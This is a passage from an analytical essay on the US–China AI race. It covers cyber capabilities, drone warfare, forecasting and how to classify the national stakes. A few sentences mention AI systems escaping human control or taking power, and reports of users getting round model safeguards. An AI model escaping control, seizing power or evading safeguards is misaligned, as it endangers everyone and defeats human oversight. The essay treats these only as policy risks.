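American companies and officials tried to use the lead to repair software before others could attack it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 partners before anyone else. The partners found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). Mozilla alone fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. In June, President Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily give the government access to such models up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners.

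A second restriction that month went much less smoothly. The administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. Lawfare reported in October that they returned on 1 July. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* explains that unauthorised people had reportedly gained access to restricted models and that users could sometimes get round the safeguards on public ones. It argues that the ban also took the tools from defenders during the short period when only defenders were supposed to have them.

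Delaying a model's release can strengthen a country only if defenders use the extra time. They did so under the April programme, but the June ban partly prevented them. OpenAI later followed the April approach by first offering a new model to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model, released in November, finds vulnerabilities and develops fixes.

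#### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, divides war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. Attackers currently have the advantage in the cyber contest because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. According to the summary in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, RAND expects AI to help defenders more in the long run by writing software with fewer flaws.

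Suppose a network has 20 flaws and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding each. The attacker has an 88% chance of finding at least one. If the defender first removes 18 of them, that chance falls to 19%. But if a better AI model gave the attacker a 50% chance of finding each remaining flaw, the chance of finding at least one would rise to 75%. Defenders therefore have to remove nearly all the flaws, and quickly. Many organisations also run old equipment that they can't easily repair, and the AI tools that protect a network are themselves a new target for attackers.

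Speed is becoming a problem for governments too. The "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. The US cyber agency cut the deadline for government offices to deal with serious flaws to three days, according to Satter (2026, *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk*).

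#### Whether cyber attacks can coerce a great power

Cyber attacks have rarely forced governments to change their policies. In 2007, attackers disrupted Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries for weeks after the government moved a Soviet war memorial, but Estonia didn't move it back. The Stuxnet worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them and added many more. Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015 and disabled Ukraine's largest mobile network in 2023, without winning any concession. *Cyber Strategy* (2018), by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, found that only about one in twenty cyber operations between rival states produced a concession.

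Threatening a cyberattack is a poor way to coerce another state. An attacker who proves it can shut down a power grid also shows the victim what to repair. The damage is usually temporary, and an attacker who wants to deny responsibility can't easily make demands.

In all these cases, skilled people, who are scarce, had to plan each operation. With AI, a state could attack thousands of systems at once and find new ways in as fast as the victim closed the old ones. That would be much worse than anything Estonia or Iran suffered. Yet Ukraine has also endured years of missile attacks on its power stations, which do more lasting damage than malware, and it has kept fighting. The United States and China could withstand at least as much, and both could retaliate with cyber attacks or military force. The more destructive an attack was, the more likely it would be to start a war rather than win a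 concession.

Cyber superiority is more useful for spying and for supporting a war that has already begun. On the morning of its invasion in 2022, Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems that Ukraine relied on, which disrupted communications but did not stop Ukraine from defending itself. AI could make such an attack much wider.

On the four tests, cyber capability does well on size and poorly on the rest. It is cheap to use but hard to convert into political gains, an advantage lasts only months, and targets can weaken it by patching software or disconnecting important systems. JPMorganChase thinks Mythos may have widened the gap between countries overnight, but it also expects China to develop comparable technology. By itself, a cyber lead is likely to bring only a marginal gain.

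### Autonomous forces

Armed forces want AI that can fly aircraft or steer drones without a pilot, partly because this would let them use far more machines than they have trained operators. The value of the extra machines depends on the relationship between numbers and quality, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described mathematically during the First World War.

Let A and B be the sizes of two forces, and let a and b be the rates at which each fighter on either side destroys enemies. If every fighter can aim at any enemy, then

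dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

These equations keep aA² − bB² constant throughout the battle, so the forces are evenly matched when aA² = bB². The numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A force half the size of its opponent, such as 100 fighters against 200, needs four times the individual effectiveness to match it, since 4 × 100² = 200².

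RAND gives the example of Germany's Me 262, the first jet fighter to enter service. It was about nine times as effective as the American P-51 Mustang, but by the square law three times as many Mustangs would match it. ScienceBlog describes a modern version with 300 very advanced autonomous jets and 950 simpler drones. If each jet is nine times as effective as a drone, the jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones would win with about 300 left.

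AI could also make large forces cheaper. A robotic fighter needs no cockpit, ejection seat or training flights. RAND estimates that one similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost about 21% as much as China's crewed J-20, so three would cost about 64% as much as one J-20.

#### When the square law fails

The law assumes that every fighter can see and shoot at the enemy. If only a few can fight at a time, as in a narrow valley, the rest of the larger force doesn't help until a place opens up. Artillery fired at an area instead of at particular targets also does more damage when there are more people in the area. In both cases a linear law fits better, and a force half the size needs fighters only twice as effective to match its opponent.

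| Size of the smaller force | Effectiveness needed under the square law | Effectiveness needed under the linear law |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2² = 4 times | 2 times |
| One third | 3² = 9 times | 3 times |
| One fifth | 5² = 25 times | 5 times |

Drones that blow themselves up are another exception. Each can hit only once, so the damage they do is roughly their number multiplied by their chance of hitting, and it again grows linearly with their number. The law also ignores surprise, supply and reinforcements.

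Lanchester's square law is a poor guide to how much numbers matter in air combat. Data from the Battle of Britain, the Pacific war and the Korean War show no clear sign of the benefit from massing aircraft that it predicts. This weakens the example of the Me 262, which American pilots often beat by catching it as it took off or landed. Numbers still clearly matter in a long war, and The Strategist's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* ranks them ahead of persistence and technical quality in a future air campaign.

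#### Better AI but fewer factories

The choice of law matters for the United States, which has better AI than China but makes fewer goods. If the United States could field half as many drones as China and 40% of them hit their targets, perfect guidance would raise the hit rate to 100%, making the drones at most 2.5 times as effective. Under the linear law, that would more than offset China's advantage in numbers. Under the square law, it would offset a disadvantage of only about 1.6 to one, so the United States would also need other improvements, such as drones that fly further, shoot first or survive longer.

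Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, are more optimistic and think large numbers of cheap drones could help American forces deter or defeat a great power with larger forces. This is convincing if the opponent relies on expensive ships and aircraft, because destroying them with drones costs less than replacing them. It is much less convincing if the opponent also builds drones, and Chinese companies already make most of the world's small commercial drones. The United States would then need its allies' factories, large stocks built up before a war, or a way to damage Chinese production.

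#### What the war in Ukraine shows

Drones have been central to the war in Ukraine. In 2024, human pilots flew most of them by remote control, according to Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, which describes his visit there. A remotely piloted drone is useless if the enemy jams its radio link. Many Ukrainian drones can therefore now steer themselves over the last few hundred metres to their target, and some long-range ones navigate for up to 600 miles by comparing camera images with stored satellite images.

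Russian forces also found a simpler answer to jamming. In 2024 they began to fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which carry the signal without radio, and Ukraine soon did the same. The cables limit a drone's range and can snag, but they solved, without AI, much of the problem that autonomy was meant to solve.

Cheap drones have helped Ukraine resist a great power. Ukraine had hardly any navy left after the invasion, but its sea drones and missiles drove much of Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea. On land, drones have made movement near the front so dangerous that neither army can advance quickly. If AI extended this pattern, great powers would find conquest harder, and the gap between them and smaller countries would narrow. So far, neither side has kept a technical advantage for long.

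Other countries are also learning from the war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes an exchange of military knowledge between China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and finds that battle-tested AI capabilities are already spreading. Military skills are reaching criminals too. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, although the paper notes that human skill, not AI knowledge, has spread to such groups so far.

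#### Hiding, finding and command

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argued that AI would help the side that was hiding more than the side that was looking, although many planners had hoped it would make the battlefield transparent. They imagined "fog of war machines", automated planners that would choose which decoys to show, which fake radio messages to send and when to move real forces unseen. RAND's report takes up the idea. According to Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, Chinese soldiers already practise similar deception, learning to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to an enemy's AI.

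Decoys can work even against a good AI system. Suppose an army hides 100 real vehicles among 900 decoys, and the enemy's AI identifies 90% of each correctly. It will pick out 90 real vehicles and mistake 90 decoys for real ones, so half the enemy's missiles will hit decoys, compared with nine in ten without the AI. The AI makes each missile five times as likely to hit a real vehicle, but the defender can restore much of the protection by building more decoys if they are cheap.

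RAND also argues that combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, one of a class for which nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer quickly. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an approximate answer is often good enough to aim a missile. RAND argues more convincingly that even a superintelligence can't analyse information that its sensors never collected.

RAND expects AI to change command less than the other contests. Armies already use a mixed system in which senior officers set goals and local units decide how to achieve them. Local units would still need to make decisions even if headquarters had better AI, because soldiers at the front know things that headquarters doesn't, and the enemy can cut communications between the two.

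Autonomous forces could have a large effect on a war, larger than cyber attacks are likely to have. But their value depends on factories and reorganisation as much as on AI. Rivals have copied battlefield innovations within months, and many of the countermeasures are cheap. Autonomous forces could change the outcome of a conventional war for a country with both good AI and strong industry, and perhaps its place among the powers, but a lead in software alone looks like a marginal gain.

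### Intelligence, planning and persuasion

A government that understands its rivals better can take advantage of them without being richer or better armed. Pruet and colleagues reported in February 2026 that, over the previous year, AI had become about as accurate as experts at forecasting world events. Governments can already consult experts, so AI that is only as accurate adds little, though more accurate AI might give them insight they lack.

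A hypothetical state wants a rival to give up a disputed island. It gains 10 if the rival yields and loses 40 if the rival fights, which happens in a quarter of such disputes. If the state can't tell which rivals will fight, it would lose 2.5 on average by pressing its demand (0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40), so it does nothing. With forecasts that are right 90% of the time, it can press only when the rival is predicted to yield, and it gains 5.75 per dispute on average. At 60% accuracy, it gains only 0.5. Better forecasting could therefore give a state real influence, but only if it were very accurate about the few decisions that matter. The rival could also behave less predictably once it knew about the forecasts.

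#### The loss of secrecy

Pruet and colleagues worry that AI could uncover secrets without spies. It might infer social secrets, such as what ministers said in a meeting about war plans, from public behaviour, and work out technological secrets, such as an unpublished way to break a code, from basic science. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret, but academics discovered it independently a few years later. A sufficiently capable AI system might independently discover many secrets at once.

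Research has shown that statistical methods can infer a surprising amount about people from their behaviour. There is much less evidence that AI can reconstruct a cabinet's deliberations, or that one state could expose its rival's secrets while protecting its own. A leader in AI also has a great deal to lose, because followers with capable models of their own could sooner rediscover its secret methods for training better models.

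#### Planning further ahead than an opponent

Pruet and colleagues also argue that a small improvement in planning could produce a sudden advantage. They define a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions whose consequences a system can reliably evaluate. A trap is a move that turns out badly but looks good to anyone who doesn't plan a minimum number of moves ahead. For example, a chess player who looks three moves ahead may take an undefended bishop and be checkmated on the fifth move, which a player who looks six moves ahead would foresee and avoid. Once only one side can see far enough ahead to recognize a trap, it can set traps that the other can't avoid. In war, an army might be lured into moving its supplies to a place that looks safe but that the enemy can later cut off.

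How much computing power this would take depends on the number of choices at each step. If a planner must examine ten options at each step, every further step takes ten times as much computing, so America's roughly tenfold advantage over China would let it plan one step further ahead. If good judgement narrows the options to two, it could plan about three steps further. A one-step advantage would help only with traps that lie exactly one step beyond what China can plan.

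War is also much less predictable than chess. If a planner predicts each step correctly 90% of the time, and errors are independent, it has a 35% chance of getting ten steps all right but only a 12% chance of getting 20 all right. To be as reliable over 20 steps as over ten, it would need to halve its error rate to about 5% per step. More computing won't help if the errors come from missing information or enemy deception. Pruet and colleagues present superhuman strategy as an open question, and no public evidence shows AI outplanning a capable opponent in a real war.

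#### Persuasion

RAND advised the US Defense Department in July 2025 to acquire generative AI quickly for its influence operations, according to the Information Professionals Association's *RAND Report Recommends Plan for DOD Influence Activities to Leverage Generative AI*. AI can write messages in many languages and reply to each person individually, which would once have taken a large staff. Experiments have found that conversations with chatbots can change people's political opinions. It is much harder to show that such persuasion could break up an alliance or change a rival's policy, because people also hear from their own governments, journalists and friends, and the rival can use the same tools. For now, persuasion is the least likely of these capabilities to change a state's rank.

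### Whether they could change rank in combination

If a state merely has better software than its rival, each of these capabilities looks marginal, but their combined effect could be large because modest improvements at successive stages of an attack multiply. If AI made American forces 60% better at finding targets, 60% better at getting that information to a weapon in time and 60% better at hitting the targets, they would be about four times as effective (1.6³ ≈ 4.1). Under the square law, a force half the size of its opponent needs a fourfold improvement to match it. If Chinese decoys cancelled the gain in finding targets, American forces would be only about 2.6 times as effective.

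Pruet and colleagues observe that new models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time, so the first laboratory to reach one important threshold is likely to be the first to reach several. A state with the best model could then have an advantage in cyber attacks, drone guidance and planning during the same few months.

New combinations of existing technologies have changed the ranking of great powers before. In May 1940, France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and some were better armoured. Both sides had access to radios and aircraft, but Germany gained an advantage by concentrating its tanks in armoured divisions, putting radios in nearly every tank and coordinating the tanks with aircraft. France fell in six weeks and lost its standing as a great power for most of the war.

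Poor organisation is also the most likely way for a state to waste a short lead in AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. Absorbing it includes coping with failures, since AI systems can be hacked or manipulated and can go wrong in unfamiliar ways. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that even a modest advantage in resilience to AI accidents could compound into a decisive edge over time. A state that rushes systems into service to exploit a lead of six or seven months may give up that advantage in resilience.

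Cyber operations, autonomous forces and intelligence analysis could together plausibly decide a conventional war between the United States and China, for example over Taiwan, if one side had already reorganised its forces and could upgrade them mainly through software. The defeated country might lose allies and influence across Asia, and perhaps its rank among the great powers. It would be far less likely to be conquered, as France was in 1940, because both countries would still have nuclear weapons.

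## How to classify what is at stake

If the United States lost a war over Taiwan, it could lose allies, influence and perhaps its rank. Americans would still choose their own government, though the people of Taiwan might no longer be able to choose theirs. Governments seldom distinguish between losing rank and losing self-government when they argue for a policy, because calling an interest vital wins more support than saying how much harm losing it would do.

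### Grades of national interest

The American political scientist Donald Nuechterlein tried to make the language more exact. In *National interests and foreign policy* (Nuechterlein, 1976), he complained that ministers, strategists and scholars all talked about vital interests as if everyone agreed on what they were. He sorted interests by subject (defence, the economy, world order and ideology) and then graded how seriously an event affects them:

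- A survival issue puts the country's existence in danger, usually through an armed attack or the threat of one.
- A vital issue is likely to do serious harm unless the government takes strong measures, which may include military force.
- A major issue could damage the country's well-being, so the government should deal with it before it gets worse.
- A peripheral issue hardly affects the country as a whole, though it may hurt some of its citizens or companies abroad.

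Nuechterlein argued that only a defence issue can put a country's survival at stake, if that means an immediate and credible threat to its existence and form of government. He reasoned that economic, ideological or world-order losses don't destroy a state at once. By that test, a Chinese lead in AI threatens American survival only if Beijing can turn it into military force. In *National Interests and Presidential Leadership*, Nuechterlein called an interest vital if it was too important to compromise, and he listed 16 factors for deciding which interests were vital.

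Applying the factors still requires judgement. Ćurčić, Dragišić and Dabetić point out in *Matrix Adaptation for Modern Challenges* that two analysts can grade the same case differently. They also draw a useful rule from Nuechterlein's scheme, that many marginal interests should not override a vital one.

The Commission on America's National Interests, a bipartisan group of politicians, former officials and scholars, published a similar scheme in *America's National Interests* (Allison, 2000). It ranked interests as vital, extremely important, important, and less important or secondary. According to a summary of the report, losing an extremely important interest would seriously harm the United States but not imperil it.

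The Commission came closest to treating rank as vital in its first list, from 1996, which included preventing a hostile power from dominating Europe or Asia, as the Belfer Center records. Tully (2000) reported for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that the 2000 list instead called for productive relations with Russia and China, because the researchers wanted more positive language. China had not become weaker in those four years. Official lists are partly diplomatic statements, so an interest's grade may rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with the danger.

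Neither list included being the world's most powerful country as a vital American interest in itself. The 2000 report treated American leadership as a way to protect the vital interests, which included preventing nuclear attacks and ensuring that allies survived.

### Three classes of stake

Three classes of stake are enough for judging an AI race. A survival stake is a state's existence or independence. A rank stake is its place among the great powers. A marginal stake is wealth, force or influence that the state could lose without losing that place. Neither of the older schemes has a separate grade for rank. Nuechterlein's category of vital issues, for example, includes some losses that would change a great power's standing and others, such as a bad financial crisis, that might not.

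Some survival stakes are much worse than others. The Soviet Union ceased to exist in 1991, but its people lived on in 15 successor states. A nuclear war could kill much of a country's population, and AI systems that escaped human control could, in the worst case, kill everyone.

An adviser classifying a case should first ask exactly what the state would lose. "The AI race" is too vague an answer, because losing it could mean selling fewer chatbots abroad or having a nuclear force that no longer deters anyone.

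It also matters whether the state could regain what it lost. The victors of the First World War limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men, but by 1940 it was again the strongest military power in Europe. Poland ceased to exist as a state in 1795 and didn't return until 1918. Britain never regained its position as the leading power. By these standards, a six-month lead in AI models is easy to regain. Of the losses in the survival class, only human extinction is certainly permanent.

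The likelihood of a loss doesn't change its class, and advisers should record the two separately. Suppose there is a 30% chance that China takes the lead in AI, a 10% chance that such a lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, and a 30% chance that Beijing would then use it to end American independence. The stake is survival, and multiplying these invented figures puts the probability of losing it at 0.9%. Advisers should report both the class and the percentage, because the class alone makes the danger sound close to certain and the percentage alone makes it sound trivial. Deciding how much added danger to accept to avoid such a loss requires a separate calculation.

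Finally, an adviser should ask who else would bear the loss. Most people in Brazil or Kenya would be little affected if the United States and China swapped first and second place, but they would suffer as much as anyone if either country lost control of a superintelligence. So by competing for first place, those two governments can expose everyone to a risk for a benefit that only one of them can gain.

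### Losing first place and losing independence

The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s. Britain remained a great power for about 70 more years and is still independent. By the early twenty-first century, its average income was about seven times its 1870 level, after inflation. The United States didn't try to govern Britain, but losing first place did greatly reduce Britain's influence. In 1956, for example, American financial pressure forced Britain to abandon its invasion of Egypt.

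Britain was lucky that its successor shared its language and much of its political tradition. China fared much worse. It probably still had the world's largest economy in 1842, when it lost the First Opium War to Britain. Over the following decades, foreign powers took some of its territory, fixed its tariffs, ran its customs service and tried their own citizens in their own courts on Chinese soil. Unlike India, China never became a colony, which shows that a state can lose some of its independence without losing all of it.

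Nuclear weapons have made it much harder for a higher-ranked state to conquer a lower-ranked one, as North Korea's survival shows. If China overtook the United States, Americans would lose their independence only if China's lead grew into a decisive strategic advantage, that advantage overcame American nuclear weapons, and Beijing used it to dictate how Americans live. People who say that losing the race means living under Chinese rule often leave out all three conditions.

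If superintelligence gave its first owner control over everyone else, losing first place would quickly put a state's independence at stake too, because the state would stay independent only if the winner allowed it. Most of the disagreement about how much is at stake in AI is therefore about whether such a decisive strategic advantage is possible. People who expect one think survival is at stake, while others think the most a state could lose is its rank.

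### Where AI capabilities belong

The table classifies the capabilities already examined from the point of view of the state that falls behind.

| Capability the rival gets first | Stake on present evidence | What would change the class |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable strike that disarms a nuclear power | Survival | Marginal or rank if some weapons would probably survive |
| Automated AI research, with a lead of months | Marginal | Rank if the faster economic growth lasted for years; survival if it led to a decisive strategic advantage |
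| Cyber operations | Marginal | Rank if they helped to decide a major war |
| Autonomous forces | Marginal for a lead in software alone | Rank if the leader also had the factories and had reorganised its forces |
| Intelligence, planning and persuasion | Marginal | Rank if one side could reliably outplan the other |
| The last three together in a war over Taiwan | Rank for the United States and China, survival for Taiwan | Survival for all three if the war became nuclear |

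Of these capabilities, only the disarming strike belongs in the survival class from the start, and it is also the least likely to work in the next decade. Automated research is harder to classify because its effect depends heavily on how fast the research advances.

Mitre (2025), a RAND researcher, told a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that AGI could produce a decisive "wonder weapon", shift the general balance of power, help non-experts make dangerous weapons, act as an independent agent that people can't control, or make the world unstable while states compete to build it. He asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers as good as the top 1% of human programmers.

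One example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate in kind. That would be a severe military loss, but the victim would still have its nuclear weapons, so it isn't a survival stake by itself. A shift in the general balance of power is a rank stake. The other three problems are different because they could hurt the United States even if China won nothing. An American model could escape its developers' control or teach a terrorist to make a pathogen, and fear of an American lead could start a war.

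#### RAND's eight scenarios

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight scenarios for what the world might look like after AGI. They differ in who benefits and in whether development is spread among several actors or led by one. Pavel, Ke and colleagues arrived at these after testing drafts in 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical analysts and former policymakers.

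| | United States gains | Its rivals gain | Both lose power | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers | Democracies lead together | A new cold war between equals | AGI spreads to many states, companies and groups | A treaty after a serious accident, with cheating |
| One leader | American dominance, as in the 1990s | Chinese dominance | AI systems take power | China risks war to avoid permanent decline |

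In the new cold war scenario, the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. In the scenario where China dominates, China spreads surveillance technology and influence across Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, while the United States struggles with unemployment and disinformation and withdraws from much of the world. The United States loses heavily in rank in both scenarios but remains independent. Survival is most clearly at stake in the scenarios where AI systems take power or the two countries go to war.

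Pavel and colleagues chose scenarios with large effects, including unlikely ones, so the number of scenarios in each class doesn't show how likely that class is. They also assume that AGI is possible and transformative. But even in a set designed for American policymakers, the worst outcomes for the United States come from accidents and war, both of which a race could make more likely.

### One race or several

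The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race whose winner would gain overwhelming economic, military and political advantages. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, disputed this in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). He thinks the United States may stay ahead in the most advanced models and computing power while China leads in putting AI into machines and selling cheap systems abroad, which he calls asymmetric bipolarity. If he is right, there will be no single moment when either country loses its rank.

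Kahl and his RAND colleague Mitre had earlier divided the contest into five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. In four of them, the countries compete to develop AGI, to use AI in national security, to spread it through the economy, and to supply the rest of the world with AI infrastructure. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both should try to avoid. Kahl and Mitre believe the United States has a narrow lead in the first race and is in a weaker position in the others.

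The races have different stakes. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said the United States would be winning if 80% of the world used American AI technology. Market share on that scale would be worth a lot of money, but it is a marginal stake unless the supplier can use it to coerce its customers or pay for much larger armed forces. Military adoption could affect rank directly by deciding a war. Either country could fail to survive the race to the bottom.

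Jackson adds that countries should subtract losses from accidents when they count what they gain from AI. Suppose two countries each gain 10 units a year from AI before accidents. The leader starts two years earlier but loses four units a year to accidents, while the follower loses two. The leader then gains six units a year and the follower eight, so starting first keeps the leader's total higher for eight years, after which the follower overtakes it.

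The main objection to separating the races is that one of them might decide the others. If AI systems greatly accelerated AI research, the country with the best models and most chips might soon have the best factories and weapons too. Rhodium Group is sceptical of Washington's focus on the best models, but accepts that self-improving AI could make the American advantage in computing more valuable and the race for the best models more important. Kahl's picture fits the evidence so far but could quickly become outdated.

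#### What losing might look like in 2035

Rhodium Group imagined two extreme outcomes of the technological contest in 2035. In "Winning", the United States and its allies combine their markets and factories, keep Chinese equipment out of critical networks, and become strong enough to negotiate safety rules with Beijing. In "Game over", American tariffs and threats drive allies away, power shortages limit new data centres, and China supplies much of the world's networks, robots and cheap AI.

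The losses in "Game over" go well beyond trade. The United States leaves Japan, South Korea and Taiwan largely to defend themselves, China's neighbours accept a Chinese sphere of influence, and several countries speed up nuclear weapons programmes. The United States has its rank at stake, since it would still be rich, armed and independent, but Taiwan could lose its self-government.

In this scenario, the United States fails mostly because of bad relations with allies, dependence on Chinese parts and a shortage of electricity. Replacing the Chinese components in Tesla's humanoid robot, for example, would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate that Rhodium Group cites. Releasing models with less testing would not help with any of these problems, so even a government that fears this outcome has little reason to cut corners on safety.

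### Whose values AI will spread

Some Americans care less about rank than about what a Chinese lead would do to freedom. Bill Drexel raised this concern in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), which argued that the competition would shape the rules of war, governments' power over their citizens, the ethics of genetic engineering and the management of catastrophic risks. China was already exporting surveillance technology, and he expected little useful cooperation from Beijing. He concluded that the United States should seek decisive technical superiority because a race was under way whether or not safety advocates liked it.

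A year later, in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) was much more doubtful about superiority. He thought neither country was likely to get far enough ahead to spread its values unchallenged, because Chinese laboratories trailed American ones by only months. He argued that the United States should pay more attention to the values companies build into AI products and to the international rules governments might agree on.

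The internet is his best evidence that inventing a technology doesn't give a country control over how others use it. American engineers designed the internet to be open and decentralised, but China turned its own part into a powerful system of censorship and surveillance, with help from American companies.

In Nuechterlein's terms, this is mainly an ideological interest, and it can't by itself threaten American survival. It could matter more to people in countries that buy surveillance systems from China, since they would live under them. That is a good reason for democracies to offer affordable alternatives and to stop their own companies from selling such systems, but a weaker reason to hurry the next frontier model.

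#### Amodei's case

Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, thinks a Chinese lead could be far more dangerous than that. His January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* compares two futures. If China obtained millions of advanced chips, both it and the United States would have extremely capable AI, and China might pull ahead by devoting more of its talent and money to military uses and combining AI with its huge industrial base. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a while, and they might make their lead permanent by using AI to build better AI.

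Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) explains what he fears an autocracy would do with such a lead. It could use swarms of autonomous weapons, watch its whole population, manipulate opinion and get better strategic advice than any human could give. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party because China is second in AI and already runs a surveillance state. He is also not certain that nuclear deterrence would hold against a much more advanced AI power. He is describing a survival stake for democracies, and he supplies steps that many other race arguments leave out.

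Critics can challenge several of those steps. An essay for the Lowy Institute argues that if American laboratories reached superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably follow closely, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. A lead would then be decisive only if it took effect almost immediately. The same reasoning applies to a Chinese lead, since American companies have several times as much computing power as Chinese ones and would be well placed to catch up. The evidence on submarines and missile defence suggests that nuclear deterrence is harder to defeat than Amodei fears, at least without a very fast jump in AI.

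Amodei's argument supports chip controls better than it supports racing. Denying chips to China slows a rival without requiring American companies to test their models less. He seems to agree, since he still favoured a slower pace in September 2026. He also warns that democratic governments and AI companies, including his own, could misuse such power. His financial interest is a reason to check his claims carefully, but it doesn't refute them.

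### How the same stake looks from Beijing

In 2011, China's government published a list of its "core interests": sovereignty, national security, territorial integrity, national reunification, political and social stability, and the conditions for continued economic development. The list did not include being first in the world. Reunification includes taking control of Taiwan, so in a war over the island, the United States would mainly risk its rank, while China would be fighting for something it has said it won't give up.

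Keeping the Communist Party in power is also on the list. Nuechterlein counts a threat to a country's form of government as a survival issue, so Chinese leaders could see AI that weakened their control at home as a survival issue, even if the country itself was in no danger.

Americans worry about losing first place, whereas Chinese leaders worry that the United States will use its present lead to keep China permanently weak, as foreign powers kept it weak after 1842. In March 2023, Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of containing, encircling and suppressing China. Washington describes its chip controls as a way to protect its lead, which fits that accusation well. Amodei writes that democracies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, and a Chinese reader can reasonably take that to mean China's permanent defeat.

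China's nuclear deterrent is also more vulnerable than that of the United States, so the same lead in AI might put rank at stake for the United States but survival at stake for China.

Pavel and colleagues describe a scenario in which China risks war because it sees its relative power falling as American AI improves and chip controls tighten. Beijing tries to reverse the decline, perhaps by moving against Taiwan. They compare this with Japan in 1941, when the United States cut off about four-fifths of Japan's oil supply and Japanese leaders decided that a war they would probably lose was better than certain decline. China has nuclear weapons and much more to lose from a break in trade, which should make it more cautious than Japan was. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, still predicts that tighter controls will lead Beijing to seek ways to pressure Washington, possibly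 over Taiwan.

Analysts can easily exaggerate how much AGI itself matters to Chinese leaders. Stokes's study for CNAS found that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but was not a guiding goal for China's AI community as it is for Silicon Valley, and might never become one. A government that expects AI to bring gradual economic benefits has less to fear from being six months behind, though American talk of total victory could make it fear that gap more.

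### Two races against rivals who were far behind

#### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American officials feared that the Soviets would soon have enough intercontinental missiles to destroy American bombers on the ground. Such a threat would have been a survival stake. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 of these missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest.

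The estimates described what Soviet industry could build, because the agencies knew little about what it was building. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Air Force intelligence, whose service wanted more bombers and missiles, gave higher figures than the Army and Navy. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

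By September 1961, satellite photographs had led the agencies to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union in fact had four operational intercontinental missiles, so the forecast of 500 was more than a hundred times too high. The gap was in America's favour, since the United States had dozens of intercontinental missiles, as well as 96 missiles on submarines.

The correction came too late to stop the American build-up. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly because the Soviet Union was so far behind. That decision brought the two countries closer to nuclear war than they had ever been.

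In 1958, American analysts correctly classified the stake as national survival, which a successful Soviet first strike would have threatened. But they wrongly inferred what the Soviet Union was doing from what it could do. Analysts could make the same mistake about Chinese chip factories or AGI projects, though satellite images of data centres now give outsiders much better evidence than American officials had then.

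#### The German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the German army began a uranium project the following year. Refugee scientists warned the American and British governments that Hitler might get an atomic bomb first. The warning was reasonable because Germany had some of the world's best physicists and controlled the uranium mines in Czechoslovakia. A Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have threatened the survival of every country at war with Germany.

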